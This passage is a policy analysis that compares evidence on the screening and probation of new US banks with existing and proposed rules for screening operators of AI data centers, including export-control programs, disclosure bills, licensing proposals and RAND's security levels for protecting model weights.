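Both advantages soon fade. The typical new bank roughly tripled in size in its first year, and early losses used up some of its capital. DeYoung found that new banks' capital ratios fell to the level of established banks within three to five years, and their share of problem loans rose to the established banks' level within three or four. Profits took about a decade to catch up. A typical five-year-old bank therefore had about the same capital ratio and share of problem loans as an older competitor, but lower earnings to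 cover its losses.

DeYoung used a statistical model to estimate two things separately: how many banks would ever fail, and how long those banks would last. The model put the share that would eventually fail at 27% to 30% for new banks and about 11% for established ones. The timing also differed:

| Share of eventual failures | New banks: years since opening | Established banks: years since the study began |
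|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| First 50% | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| First 75% | 8.7 | 9.9 |

The new banks' figures lie on a curve with a simple formula. If *t* is a bank's age in quarters, the share of eventual failures that have happened by then is:

x ÷ (1 + x), where x = (t ÷ 27.4)^4.7

This gives about 2% at three years (12 quarters), 19% at five years and 53% at seven. The type of curve DeYoung chose always starts at zero risk, which may make the three-year figure slightly too low. But new banks start with so much capital that very few could fail in their first years anyway.

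A three-year probation thus ends before nearly all the failures happen. It could still prevent some of them, because a loan that ruins a bank in its seventh year may have been made in its third. But examiners may see few signs of trouble during probation. The banks in Lee and Yom's sample that failed did so at a little over seven years old on average, and their capital, earnings and loans began to deteriorate about three years earlier. The decline therefore tended to begin in the fifth year, after a three-year probation would have ended.

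A longer probation would have let examiners watch that decline more closely, but the banks had already made the bad loans by then. To prevent the failures, examiners would have had to limit lending while the loans still looked healthy.

The state of the economy matters as well as a bank's age. In DeYoung's study, banks that opened in 1980 and 1981 had about seven years to mature before the worst of the failures, and their risk of failing peaked at about the same level as that of established banks. The peak was about twice as high for banks that opened in 1984 and 1985. These results support the seven-year probation that the FDIC adopted in 2009 better than the three-year probation it uses now, but no fixed length suits every bank. A bank that opens early in a long expansion may have matured before a recession arrives, while another may face a recession in its fourth year.

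Jones, Myers and Wilkinson make the best case for three years in *Considering Bank Age and Performance for De Novo Status* (Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, 2022). They tested whether a new bank could be identified from its accounts. They trained a statistical model to tell banks up to three years old from banks at least 14 years old, using measures such as capital, profits and loan growth, and then applied it to other banks of all ages.

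Almost all banks still looked new in their second year. In the third year the results varied widely, and from the fourth year most banks looked established. About 23% of the banks in their first three years already looked established, so Jones and colleagues suggest regulators could consider performance as well as age. They admit the savings would be small, because most of these banks would leave probation less than a year early.

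But a bank that looks established may not be safe. One reason banks stop looking new is that their capital ratio falls, and DeYoung's results suggest that this is when failure becomes more likely. Jones and colleagues measured when new banks come to resemble older ones, not when their failure rate falls to that of older banks. Their results are a reason to end rules that make sense only for start-ups, such as checks on whether a bank is growing into its planned size, but a weaker reason to end the higher capital requirement.

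### What the failed banks had in common

Lee and Yom compared the finances of the new banks that failed with those of the banks that survived:

| Average share of assets | Failed | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | 7.2% | 11.6% |
| Pre-tax income | −2.9% | −0.1% |
| Loans in serious trouble | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Construction and development loans | 19.5% | 9.5% |
| Funding from less stable sources | 32.9% | 26.0% |

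The first three rows mostly show that failing banks were in poor health, as expected. The fourth is more useful because banks choose how much construction lending to do, and a regulator can limit it. Construction lending, unlike most other kinds of lending, still strongly predicted failure after Lee and Yom accounted for the banks' financial health.

Problems with construction loans can also be hard to detect. A bank often lends a builder extra money at the start, called an interest reserve, to pay the interest until the project is finished. The interest is then paid on time even if nobody wants to buy the houses, so an examiner who looked only for late payments wouldn't notice a problem until the reserve ran out.

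Rapid growth was a less reliable warning. Almost every new bank grows quickly because it needs more business to cover its rent and salaries. The survivors' assets grew by an average of 30.5% a year, compared with 14.6% at the banks that failed, perhaps because banks in trouble stop expanding. But Lee and Yom cite earlier research that linked rapid growth to failures among new savings and loan associations in the 1980s. The assets a young bank buys with its new deposits may matter more than how fast the deposits arrive. This fits the FDIC's finding after the crisis that some young banks had moved into riskier business without adequate controls.

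Failure rates varied widely by location. In Georgia, 38% of the new banks failed, compared with 7% in California. The FDIC approved both groups under the same seven factors, though the states had different chartering authorities and property markets. New banks also tended to open where the local boom was strongest. In counties where they opened, construction loans made up 9% of local banks' assets on average, about twice the share elsewhere.

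This points to a weakness in judging a bank partly by its market. The local figures that examiners use to forecast a new bank's deposits look best during a boom. A bank applying to open in a fast-growing suburb in 2006 would have had strong local figures to support its application, but it might have been two years old when house prices fell.

In 2005 Yom, an FDIC economist, warned in *Recently Chartered Banks' Vulnerability to Real Estate Crisis* that new banks look sound in their early years but are more likely to fail later. Yom found that they held more construction and commercial property loans than older banks. Another 373 community banks opened from 2006 to 2008. Knowing which loans were dangerous evidently did not enable regulators to prevent the failures that followed.

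### What failure rates leave out

These figures don't show how many failures the application process prevented. Suppose 100 groups apply to open a bank. Regulators turn away 20, and 10 of the other 80 later fail, so the observed failure rate is 12.5% regardless of how the rejected groups would have done. If all 20 would have failed, screening cut the rate from 30% to 12.5%. If only two or three would have failed, screening left the rate about the same and kept out 17 or 18 sound banks.

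It is hard to tell whether screening prevents failures, because we can observe only the banks that regulators approved. Statisticians call this a selection problem. Many weak applicants withdraw and others never apply, which makes the problem worse. Jones and colleagues write that banks that complete the application process seem well placed to mature within three years. That may be true, but some of the rejected groups might have done just as well.

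One way to avoid the problem is to compare periods with stricter and looser rules. Until 1991, a new national bank received deposit insurance automatically with its charter. Since then, every new bank has needed the FDIC's approval to be insured. After the failures of the 1980s, regulators also began requiring new banks to hold extra capital. The failure rate for new banks then fell from 23% in DeYoung's sample to 12.8% in Lee and Yom's, which looks like a success for the stricter rules.

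But failures among established banks fell by nearly as large a proportion, from 8% to 4.9%. New banks failed 2.9 times as often as established ones in the earlier period and 2.6 times as often in the later one. This comparison is rough because DeYoung followed most banks for longer and counted some rescues as failures. Even so, the second approval and the extra capital did not make new banks nearly as safe as established ones.

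The seven-year rule is no easier to judge, because it came after the banks most at risk had already made their bad loans, and hardly any new banks opened while it was in force.

Regulators could learn more from records they already have. FDIC examiners rate each applicant's proposed management, and the agency could check whether banks with the best ratings failed less often than banks that barely passed. If the failure rates were no lower, the ratings would have little value as a forecast. The comparison would still leave out rejected applicants, but those who were narrowly rejected probably resemble those who barely passed. For a more rigorous test, the FDIC could admit some borderline applicants at random. It would have to pay depositors if those banks failed, so the agency would be hard to persuade.

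### The cost of keeping banks out

The 133 new banks that failed cost the insurance fund an estimated $8.9 billion, or about $67 million each. They made up 27% of all bank failures from 2008 to 2015 but only 14.3% of the cost, because they were small. The failure of one large bank, IndyMac, cost more than $12 billion. The losses from new banks average about $8.5 million across all 1,042 that opened.

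But 634 of the new banks were still operating in September 2015, with $214 billion of loans and leases. Not all of that lending is a net gain, because some customers would have borrowed elsewhere. Small banks are especially important to small businesses, though, because their loan officers can consider things that a large bank's formulas leave out. If regulators had refused applicants at random, they would have kept out nearly seven banks that did not fail for every one that did. Screening has to be much more accurate than random refusal to be justified.

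After 2009, almost no one opened a bank. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, and Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, both measured the fall:

| Years | New banks per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–2006 | 185 | Jones and colleagues |
| 1976–2009 | More than 130 | Adams and Gramlich |
| 2000–2008 | 116 (community banks only) | Lee and Yom |
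| 2010–2015 | Fewer than one | Adams and Gramlich |
| 2010–2024 | Fewer than seven | Jones and colleagues |

The counts after 2009 differ partly because Adams and Gramlich left out new subsidiaries of existing banks. On either count, the drop in new banks had a large effect on the total number of banks. McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, found that banks were closing or merging at about the same rate as before the crisis, but new ones were not replacing them. The number of independent banks fell by 836 from 2007 to 2013. McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015), in *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession*, estimated by simulation that it would have fallen by 269 with a more typical number of new banks.

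### How much of the fall came from regulation?

Low interest rates especially hurt new banks. An established bank still earns interest on loans it made when rates were higher, while a new one has only recent loans and a lot of cash. Adams and Gramlich, two economists at the Federal Reserve, built a model of where and when banks open. It used yearly data for every US county from 1976 to 2013, including interest rates, population and income, and an on-off variable for the years from 2010 onward to capture anything else that changed after the crisis.

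The model predicted 136 new banks for 2006, close to the actual 145. With the interest rates and local economies of 2013, but without the post-2010 variable, it predicted 34. The weak economy and low rates could therefore explain a 75% fall without any new regulation. When Adams and Gramlich instead kept the healthy economy of 2006 and switched on the post-2010 variable, the prediction fell to nine, a drop of 94%.

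These percentages add up to more than 100 because either near-zero interest rates or the new rules would have been enough to deter some organizers. The 94% includes the effects of regulation and of everything else that changed around 2010 and was not in the model, such as investors' fear of another crisis. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation by itself could have caused between none and 93% of the fall.

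They offer one piece of evidence against blaming the longer probation. Existing banks, which were not subject to the FDIC's seven-year rule, also expanded into far fewer new areas at about the same time. Something else must have made expansion unattractive to them, although it could have been a different regulation.

McCord and colleagues doubted that the economy was the main cause. They pointed out that under Adams and Gramlich's model, almost no new banks would open even if the economy fully recovered. Banks also earned about as much from interest after the 2007–2009 recession as they had after the 2001 recession, when many more new banks opened. The only new bank to open in 2013 was the Bank of Bird-in-Hand in Pennsylvania, which served an Amish community. Its organizers said the application was much longer and more demanding than in the past.

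Rising interest rates later tested the two views. In 2016 the FDIC wrote that, if Adams and Gramlich were right, new charters should increase as rates returned to normal. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate above 5% in 2023, and community banks' income rose sharply, but few new banks opened. Low rates may have started the decline, but they could not have been the only reason it continued.

Jones and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline in new banks mainly to technology. Online banking lets a large bank serve a distant town without opening a branch, so the town has less need for a bank of its own. Large banks can also spread the cost of software over more customers. In national figures from 1960 to 2023, Jones and colleagues found fewer new banks in years with more private spending on information technology. Regulation also reduced the number of new banks, but changing it would probably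 not bring the old numbers back.

The explanation is plausible, especially since each peak in new banks after 1983 was lower than the one before. The statistics are less convincing. The model has eight explanatory variables and only 64 years of data, and technology spending generally rose over that time. Anything else that changed steadily, such as the growing dominance of large banks, could produce a similar result. The main measure of regulation is the number of pages in the *Federal Register*, which publishes federal rules on all subjects, not just banking.

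Recent applications suggest that regulators' attitudes matter too. The OCC received fewer than four applications a year from 2011 to 2014, but 40 in the 18 months to August 2026, or about 27 a year. Technology mattered no less during those months, but the agency became more welcoming under Gould, who accuses earlier regulators of signaling that applicants "need not apply".

The two groups of applicants differ, though. The 40 include trust banks, and many recent applicants are financial technology or cryptocurrency firms rather than small-town lenders. Technology may have weakened the case for opening a local bank while creating a different kind of applicant. The increase in applications had also not yet led to an increase in banks, since only Erebor had opened as a new full-service national bank by then.

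### Evidence for each part of the system

The evidence is strongest for capital. In DeYoung's sample, new banks with more capital at the end of their first year were more likely to survive the next 13 years. Capital made no significant difference to the survival of established banks. DeYoung took this as support for the higher capital requirements that regulators had since imposed on new banks. Part of the effect may come from the organizers, because people who can raise more money may also be better at running a bank. But capital also helps directly, by absorbing losses.

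Capital requirements may also deter people from starting banks. Jones and colleagues found that fewer new banks opened in years when new banks started with more capital, though this does not prove that the requirements deterred organizers. Holding extra capital for three years did not save the banks that failed after 2008, most of which had finished or nearly finished that period.

Some evidence on screening comes from the 1980s, when many states refused a charter if they thought a town already had enough banks. The OCC left that question to the market and approved applicants more freely. After accounting for other differences, DeYoung found that new national banks were no more likely to fail than new state banks. Whalen (2012), in *Recent De Novo Bank Failures*, found the same for 1,015 banks that opened between 1996 and early 2003. Unlike DeYoung, Whalen worked for the OCC, which had an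 interest in that answer.

These results are a good reason not to refuse banks merely to protect existing ones from competition. We can learn little from them about the rest of the screening, because both the OCC and the states checked applicants' managers and plans. Nobody has compared new banks whose managers were vetted with similar banks whose managers were not. The case for checking managers' competence and honesty therefore rests mostly on common sense and on the harm a wrong decision could do.

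Rules for new banks can also backfire. Some states barred anyone from buying a new bank for its first few years, supposedly to discourage speculators from applying for charters. New banks in those states were more likely to fail, probably because a weak bank could not sell itself to a stronger one. A later paper, *De Novo Bank Exit* (DeYoung 2003), found only mixed evidence that rules meant to make new banks less fragile had worked.

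Trouble seems easier to predict at new banks than at established ones, which is the most encouraging result for monitoring. DeYoung tested 17 characteristics of new banks and their surroundings, mostly from around their first year, and 10 of them helped predict whether the bank would survive. For established banks, only four of 15 did. High lending, bad loans and low profits in a new bank's first year were all warning signs. Examiners could use them to decide which banks need a longer probation, instead of releasing all banks on the same date.

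Predicting that a bank will fail helps only if its supervisor then acts and the bank cannot easily switch to another supervisor. Whalen found that 75 of the 1,015 banks had changed their main federal supervisor by mid-2010. Banks that switched from a national to a state charter, and state banks that changed federal supervisors without changing charters, were more likely to fail than state banks that made no change. Troubled banks may have sought a more lenient supervisor, or the new supervisor may have let them take more risk. Since 2010, federal law has allowed a weak bank's current supervisor to block a change of charter.

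## Which rules already screen the operators of large AI data centers?

A company that runs a large AI data center in the United States usually has no supervisor, whereas a bank always has one, even if a troubled bank can sometimes switch to another. As of December 2026, there appears to be no federal license to operate such a data center, so a new firm can switch on tens of thousands of chips before any agency has checked whether it can protect them.

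A firm that wants to build a large AI data center needs the local government's permission to build on the land, and environmental regulators may have to approve its backup generators. The utility also has to agree to supply the power, and might turn down even a careful firm because the local grid is full. These decisions concern the building and its neighbors, so a firm with no security staff could get every permit.

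Export law comes closest to screening the operator itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which foreign buyers may receive advanced American chips, and since 2024 it has tried several ways of judging the data centers where they would be installed. But its rules apply only when chips go abroad, so they don't cover a firm that buys chips in the United States and installs them in Texas.

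### Advance approval for trusted data centers

An exporter normally needs a license to ship advanced chips to a restricted destination. In October 2024, BIS began letting data center operators apply for approval in advance, as "validated end users" (VEUs). Suppliers could then ship to an approved operator without getting a license for each order. The program covered every country where the chips needed a license, except those under a US arms embargo, such as China.

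The application was nearly as broad as a new bank's. Under the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the notice that created the program, operators had to describe:

- their current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it
- any dealings with organizations on US sanctions and export blacklists
- their physical security, cybersecurity and plans for handling incidents
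- how they vetted employees and controlled access by staff and tenants
- how much computing power each intended use would need
- their network, service providers and supply chain
- how they trained staff to follow export rules

The estimate of computing power for each use is the closest equivalent to a bank's business plan. If an operator asked for 50,000 chips to do work that needed 5,000, officials could ask what the other 45,000 were for.

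Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviewed applications together. They looked at the operator's record on export controls, its business relationships and its ability to prevent misuse of its chips, and they could visit the site before deciding. They also considered whether the operator's government had given assurances about the technology's use. If they approved the application, BIS sent the operator a letter with conditions suited to the risks. For example, the operator might have to keep out people working for blacklisted organizations or limit the computing power it sold to companies from countries of concern.

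The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* required approved operators to report twice a year which chips they had, when the chips had arrived and who had received them, along with a list of their customers and what each was doing with the compute. Operators also had to let officials inspect their records on site. BIS could change, suspend or revoke an approval at any time.

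A rejected operator was much better off than a rejected bank, because the program was an optional, faster route to the chips and the operator's suppliers could still apply for ordinary licenses. The program was also less strict about changes. Erebor needs written non-objection before a significant change of plan, but a data center operator only had to report a material change promptly, so it could have new owners before BIS knew about them.

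The conditions also depended on the chips more than on the operator. If BIS stopped requiring a license for a type of chip, the operator no longer had to obey the conditions attached to those chips, even if its security was poor. That makes sense for export control, since older chips become less sensitive, but it would make less sense for a screen meant to protect model weights, because a thief can copy weights from an old chip as easily as from a new one.

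### The stricter rules of January 2025

The Biden administration published a much broader rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, 2025. It divided countries into three tiers, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) explains. Those in the first would be exempt from licensing, those in the second could expect approval, and those in the third, including China, could expect refusal. The rule also split the data center program into "universal" VEUs, which could operate in many countries under one approval, and "national" VEUs, which needed approval for a particular country.

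The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, which were part of the rule, are the most detailed entry standards for data center operators that the US government has published in its export rules. They required either a "demonstrated track record" of meeting security standards or a "credible plan" to meet them. A new neocloud could therefore have qualified based on its plan, as a new bank does.

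Many of the requirements dealt with theft. Operators had to station guards around the clock or install a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response time. They had to vet anyone with unescorted access and store the weights of the most advanced models on devices that held no other organization's data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm every year that the site met federal security standards.

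The guidelines also covered slow leaks of a model's weights. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow set of functions and review it thoroughly. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so a one-terabyte model could leak in that time at only 63 kilobytes a second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection. A regulator that only looked for sudden large downloads would miss such a leak.

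Operators also had to disclose investors and lenders from embargoed countries, apart from very small holdings in some listed companies. The guidelines list an operator's "financial viability" among the signs that a foreign government might gain influence over the firm. Officials would therefore have looked at the accounts to find out who might rescue or pressure the operator, rather than whether it could pay its rent for 15 years. The two questions overlap, though, because a firm short of money is more likely to accept a dubious investor.

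A universal VEU had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new country, and BIS could respond with extra conditions or a license requirement. New banks face a similar rule when they change their plans. Other limits had little to do with how well a firm ran its data centers. For example, a US company with universal status could keep no more than half its AI computing power outside the United States, however secure its foreign sites were.

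None of this took effect in practice. BIS announced in May 2025, under the Trump administration, that it would not enforce the rule. It sent the White House a draft replacement in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The guidelines were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026. On November 19, 2026, BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 22 months after publishing it.

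It is less clear whether the original 2024 program is still in effect. The 2025 rule had rewritten it, and BIS does not mention it in its summary of the November changes. An operator that wants VEU status today would first have to ask BIS whether operators can still apply.

### Export licenses since November 2026

The November rule is mainly about renting chips. BIS decided in 2009 that export rules did not cover providing cloud computing capacity, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in another country.

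*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) now requires exporters to get a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that sells a significant amount of compute to companies that are based in Macau or an embargoed country, or whose parent company is. The bureau considers each application individually. It exempts compute for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see in an online store.

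BIS sets the threshold for a "significant" amount at 12 million in total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That is far fewer than the about 104,000 newer chips that Nscale planned to install at one site in Texas.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together "linked" data centers, which share resources as a single system. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several of its own linked sites. But a customer that rented 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators would apparently stay below the limit at all five. Heim and colleagues discussed this splitting problem in 2024.

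The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. If an overseas data center starts selling that much compute to a Chinese company, it needs a license of its own. A data center that was already doing so before the rule came out has until February 17, 2027 to get a license, or it may lose access to future exports. Operators therefore have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

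BIS also singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places from which chips are especially likely to be diverted. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips there, whoever the data center's customers are. They are exempt if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files certain reports. An American startup with no experience would qualify for the exemption, while a Singaporean company that had run secure data centers for 20 years would not. Bank regulators give easier terms to applicants they know well, but they consider the parent's finances and record as well as where it is based.

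The export rules for the United Arab Emirates are closer to individual chartering. BIS relaxed its controls on the country in July 2026, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that only approved entities benefit from the new framework for AI chips. Exporters must check that the recipient and every end user are on the approved list, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Companies in the UAE, including subsidiaries of American AI companies, can ask to be added to the list.

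A new operator's obligations to BIS therefore depend heavily on where it is based and where it builds:

| New operator | Site | What it needs before advanced chips arrive |
|---|---|---|
| American | Texas | Nothing from BIS |
| American | Malaysia | No license if the exporter files the reports, unless it will sell a significant amount of compute to companies from embargoed countries |
| Singaporean | Malaysia | An export license |
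| Emirati | UAE | A place on the approved list, or a license |
| Chinese | China | An export license, which BIS may refuse |

For the last case, BIS set conditions in a January 2026 rule on chip exports to China and Macau (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter can ship at most half as many units of a product there as it ships to customers for use in the United States. An outside laboratory has to test the chips before they leave, and the recipient has to check its customers so that barred users cannot log in remotely. If the recipient will rent out the chips, the exporter also has to list the intended remote users from China, Russia and several other countries, according to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*. The exporter has to verify that these users are not military and will not pass trained model weights to anyone unauthorized.

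These conditions are strict, but BIS relies on the exporter to vouch for the data center. The exporter makes money only if the sale goes ahead, and it has little control over the operator once it has delivered the chips. A bank examiner, by contrast, can return every year and look at the bank's own records. BIS had a similar arrangement under the VEU program, where operators agreed in advance to inspections.

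### Customer checks for cloud companies

Other proposals would make cloud companies responsible for knowing who uses their chips. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim borrowed this idea from banking in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Under their proposal, providers would verify the identity of customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Officials would adjust the threshold as AI changed, so that ordinary users stayed exempt.

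Their best argument is that a cloud company keeps control after the sale and can cut off a suspicious customer the same day, whereas a government can stop a shipment of chips but can do little once the buyer has them. A cloud company can also sell someone a modest amount of compute and refuse a larger amount, which is harder with chips because a buyer can accumulate them over time.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to write customer-identification rules for cloud computing, which the department proposed in January 2024. The rules would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have issued a final version. Since November 2026, the export rule has required data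 centers abroad to investigate who owns their customers, but a data center in Texas faces no equivalent rule written for AI compute.

The 2024 proposal would have left the cloud companies largely unexamined. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper by Heim and colleagues from the same year, suggested licenses and prudential rules for providers that could have closed that gap, but the main 2026 bills on data centers include neither.

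### Senator Warner's bills

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a package of AI bills. The Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S.5054) deals most directly with data centers. It would cover any data center with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not it runs AI. That is enough power for about 18,000 H100 chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server.

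At least 180 days before opening, the operator would have to file estimates of its electricity and water use, its backup power and its distance from neighboring property. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that existing sites would also have to file and operators would then report every year. The government would publish the results. Operators could not use nondisclosure agreements to keep the required information secret.

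The 180-day deadline resembles a bank's application period, except that nobody would have to approve anything during it. An operator could open on the planned date even if its estimates were alarming. The purpose seems to be to give local officials and residents time to object through the ordinary permit process. The reports would not cover who controls the chips or how well the operator protects them.

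Negligent failures to report could cost operators up to $50,000 a day, and knowing failures up to $100,000. An operator that negligently missed the deadline and filed on opening day, 180 days late, would owe at most $9 million. It is uncertain who would collect the fines. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, summarizes the bill as allowing the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency to fine operators. Lawyers at King & Spalding found that the draft lets states impose penalties but names no federal agency to impose them where states choose not to.

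S.5054 would also use a tax break to encourage greener construction. Companies can often deduct much of the cost of new equipment in the first year, a benefit called bonus depreciation. AI data centers would lose it unless they earned a Gold or Platinum rating under LEED, a certification for green buildings, or met an equivalent standard. But another bill in the package, the National Workforce Transition Fund Act, would deny bonus depreciation for property in AI data centers for five years and use the money to help workers. If Congress passed both without reconciling them, operators would have little tax reason to seek certification during those years.

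A third bill, on access to AI models before release, concerns developers. None of the three would create a license for operators. King & Spalding thought the package was unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends, so Warner would probably have to reintroduce it in 2027.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to pause construction of new AI data centers until the country has strong safeguards. Warner said a pause "would be idiocy" and would help China move ahead, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). A pause would also treat careful and careless builders alike, and it would not affect operators that had already opened.

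### A license for the data center

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), an article on the legal site Lawfare, contains the clearest published suggestion of an operating license. Smith, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, divides the making of an advanced model into three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and releasing it. He suggests the government could require a license at each stage. In his example, Microsoft would need a license for the high-performance data centers where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to release it.

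Smith argues for licensing data centers because a license to release a model comes too late to prevent theft. If a cluster has serious security flaws, another country could steal the model before its developer applies to release it. A data center license could require secure buildings and hardware, and developers could agree to limit access to their models and guard against disloyal employees.

Smith also warns that complicated licensing rules could entrench a few powerful companies, and that an agency without technical expertise might leave important gaps. The Commerce Department knows export controls, and the Energy Department runs some of the world's most powerful computers through its national laboratories, but neither is an obvious choice to run the whole system. Smith thinks speed may matter most, because the industry changes quickly. The OCC aims to decide on bank charters within 120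 days, which would be a long wait for a company that already has its chips.

The article is short and leaves out most of what a bank regulator would want to settle, including what size of cluster would need a license, whether an applicant would have to prove it had enough money, and how often anyone would inspect the site. AI companies have since proposed a self-regulatory organization modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to King & Spalding, but it would set safety standards for developing advanced models, not for running data centers.

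### How these schemes compare with a bank charter

| Scheme | Entry review | Conditions | Later checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center VEU, 2024 | Security, customers and export record | Written for each operator | Reports twice a year, site inspections | Uncertain |
| AI Diffusion Rule's VEU standards, 2025 | The same, plus detailed ownership checks | Long common list, with more possible | Yearly outside audit, government checks | Never enforced; mostly removed |
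| UAE approved list, 2026 | Firm by firm | Chips only for approved recipients and users | Exporters check end uses | In force |
| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Only if an export license is needed | BIS can add them to a license | Operators investigate customers | In force; comments close January 19, 2027 |
| Cloud customer-identification rule, 2024 | None of the operator | Verify foreign customers | Reports on some foreign AI training | Proposed; apparently not final |
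| Warner's S.5054, 2026 | None; disclosure before opening | Green certification for a tax break | Yearly public reports | Introduced |
| Smith's data center license, 2024 | Yes, mainly for security | Secure buildings and hardware | Not specified | Published suggestion |

The Validated End-User (VEU) program had most of the elements of a bank charter, though it was voluntary and applied only abroad. It did not test whether the operator would stay in business. Its published criteria do not require minimum capital, a profit forecast, or managers who have run a data center before. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had little reason to ask for these, because a bankrupt operator is a national security problem mainly if the wrong person buys its chips.

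None of the schemes appears to put new operators on probation. Under the 2025 standards, an operator with only a credible plan would have faced the same yearly audit and twice-yearly reports as one that had run secure sites for a decade. The standards scheduled no review in which BIS would compare the new operator's plan with what it had built.

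## What would a charter-style review ask of a new compute operator?

A regulator would need a specific plan from a new compute operator to check whether the operator was following it. Bank regulators get such a plan from the charter application, and most parts of that application have a rough equivalent for AI data centers. Some of these equivalents already appear in export forms or published security standards. Others have no published precedent, so the argument for them depends on the comparison with banks.

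The closest existing form is the Commerce Department's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, which lists what data center operators abroad had to submit to get advance approval for chips. For security, the usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report that sorts protective measures into five levels by the attackers they should stop.

| In a bank's application | For a compute operator | Where the idea comes from |
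|---|---|---|
| Business plan | Chips, power, sites, tenant types and subcontractors for three years | BIS asked for chips, sites, customers and suppliers; the power figures and the forecast are analogies with banking |
| Risk controls | Security design for the building, network and staff | BIS and RAND |
| Managers' experience | Competence in security, export compliance and operations | Partly RAND; individual approval is an analogy |
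| Checks on large shareholders | Checks on large owners, and on lenders with control rights | RAND proposes vetting investors; covering lenders is an extension |
| Capital | Money set aside for a secure shutdown | Analogy |
| Preopening examination | Inspection and attempted theft before tenants move in | RAND proposes the tests; making opening depend on them is an analogy |

### Chips, power and tenants

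BIS asked operators to justify the chips they wanted, but a charter-style plan would also include a three-year growth forecast. Otherwise an operator could win approval with one carefully planned site and then open ten more.

A regulator could test the plan by comparing the number of chips with the power available at the site. At the Texas site that Nscale leases from Ionic Digital, the original lease covered 234 megawatts, according to Measured AI, and Nscale planned to install about 104,000 chips, or one for every 2.25 kilowatts. At that rate, an applicant that wanted 70,000 similar chips for a 100-megawatt site would have enough power for only about 44,000. It might have made a mistake, or it might be planning to send the other chips elsewhere. The regulator could take the power figure from the utility's connection agreement instead of relying on the applicant's own.

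*The AI Race Beyond Chips* (Yu, 2026) points out that an operator with permission to buy chips still needs a substation, a grid connection and financing before it has a working data center. Yu wants governments to track how many megawatts come online and which customers get them, rather than rely on announced totals. He also asks whether a project could survive lower demand, more expensive power, or chips that age faster than the loans are repaid. Bank organizers have to answer similar questions in their worst-case scenarios. For a compute operator, the regulator would mainly want to know what the managers would cut first if money ran short, because cutting the night guards, for example, would make the data center less secure.

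The plan should describe the types of tenant because they determine how much security the site needs. A developer training an unreleased model has far more to lose than a firm running a model that anyone can download. The plan should also cover subcontractors, since they often have access. RAND cites the breach of the retailer Target, in which attackers reached the financial information of 110 million customers through the heating and cooling system. An AI data center depends even more on its cooling, so the plan should list which contractors can connect to that equipment and from where.

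### Choosing a security standard

RAND's five levels would let a regulator set different requirements for different tenants:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guards, visitor logs, encryption keys in a managed system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Approval by several people for sensitive actions, searches for hidden devices, attempted break-ins by testers |
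| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, attempts to steal the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone |

SL3 looks like a sensible minimum for an operator that holds valuable unreleased models, because SL2 does not protect against insiders such as a bribed technician. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. A regulator could therefore defend an SL3 requirement more easily than a detailed SL5 one.

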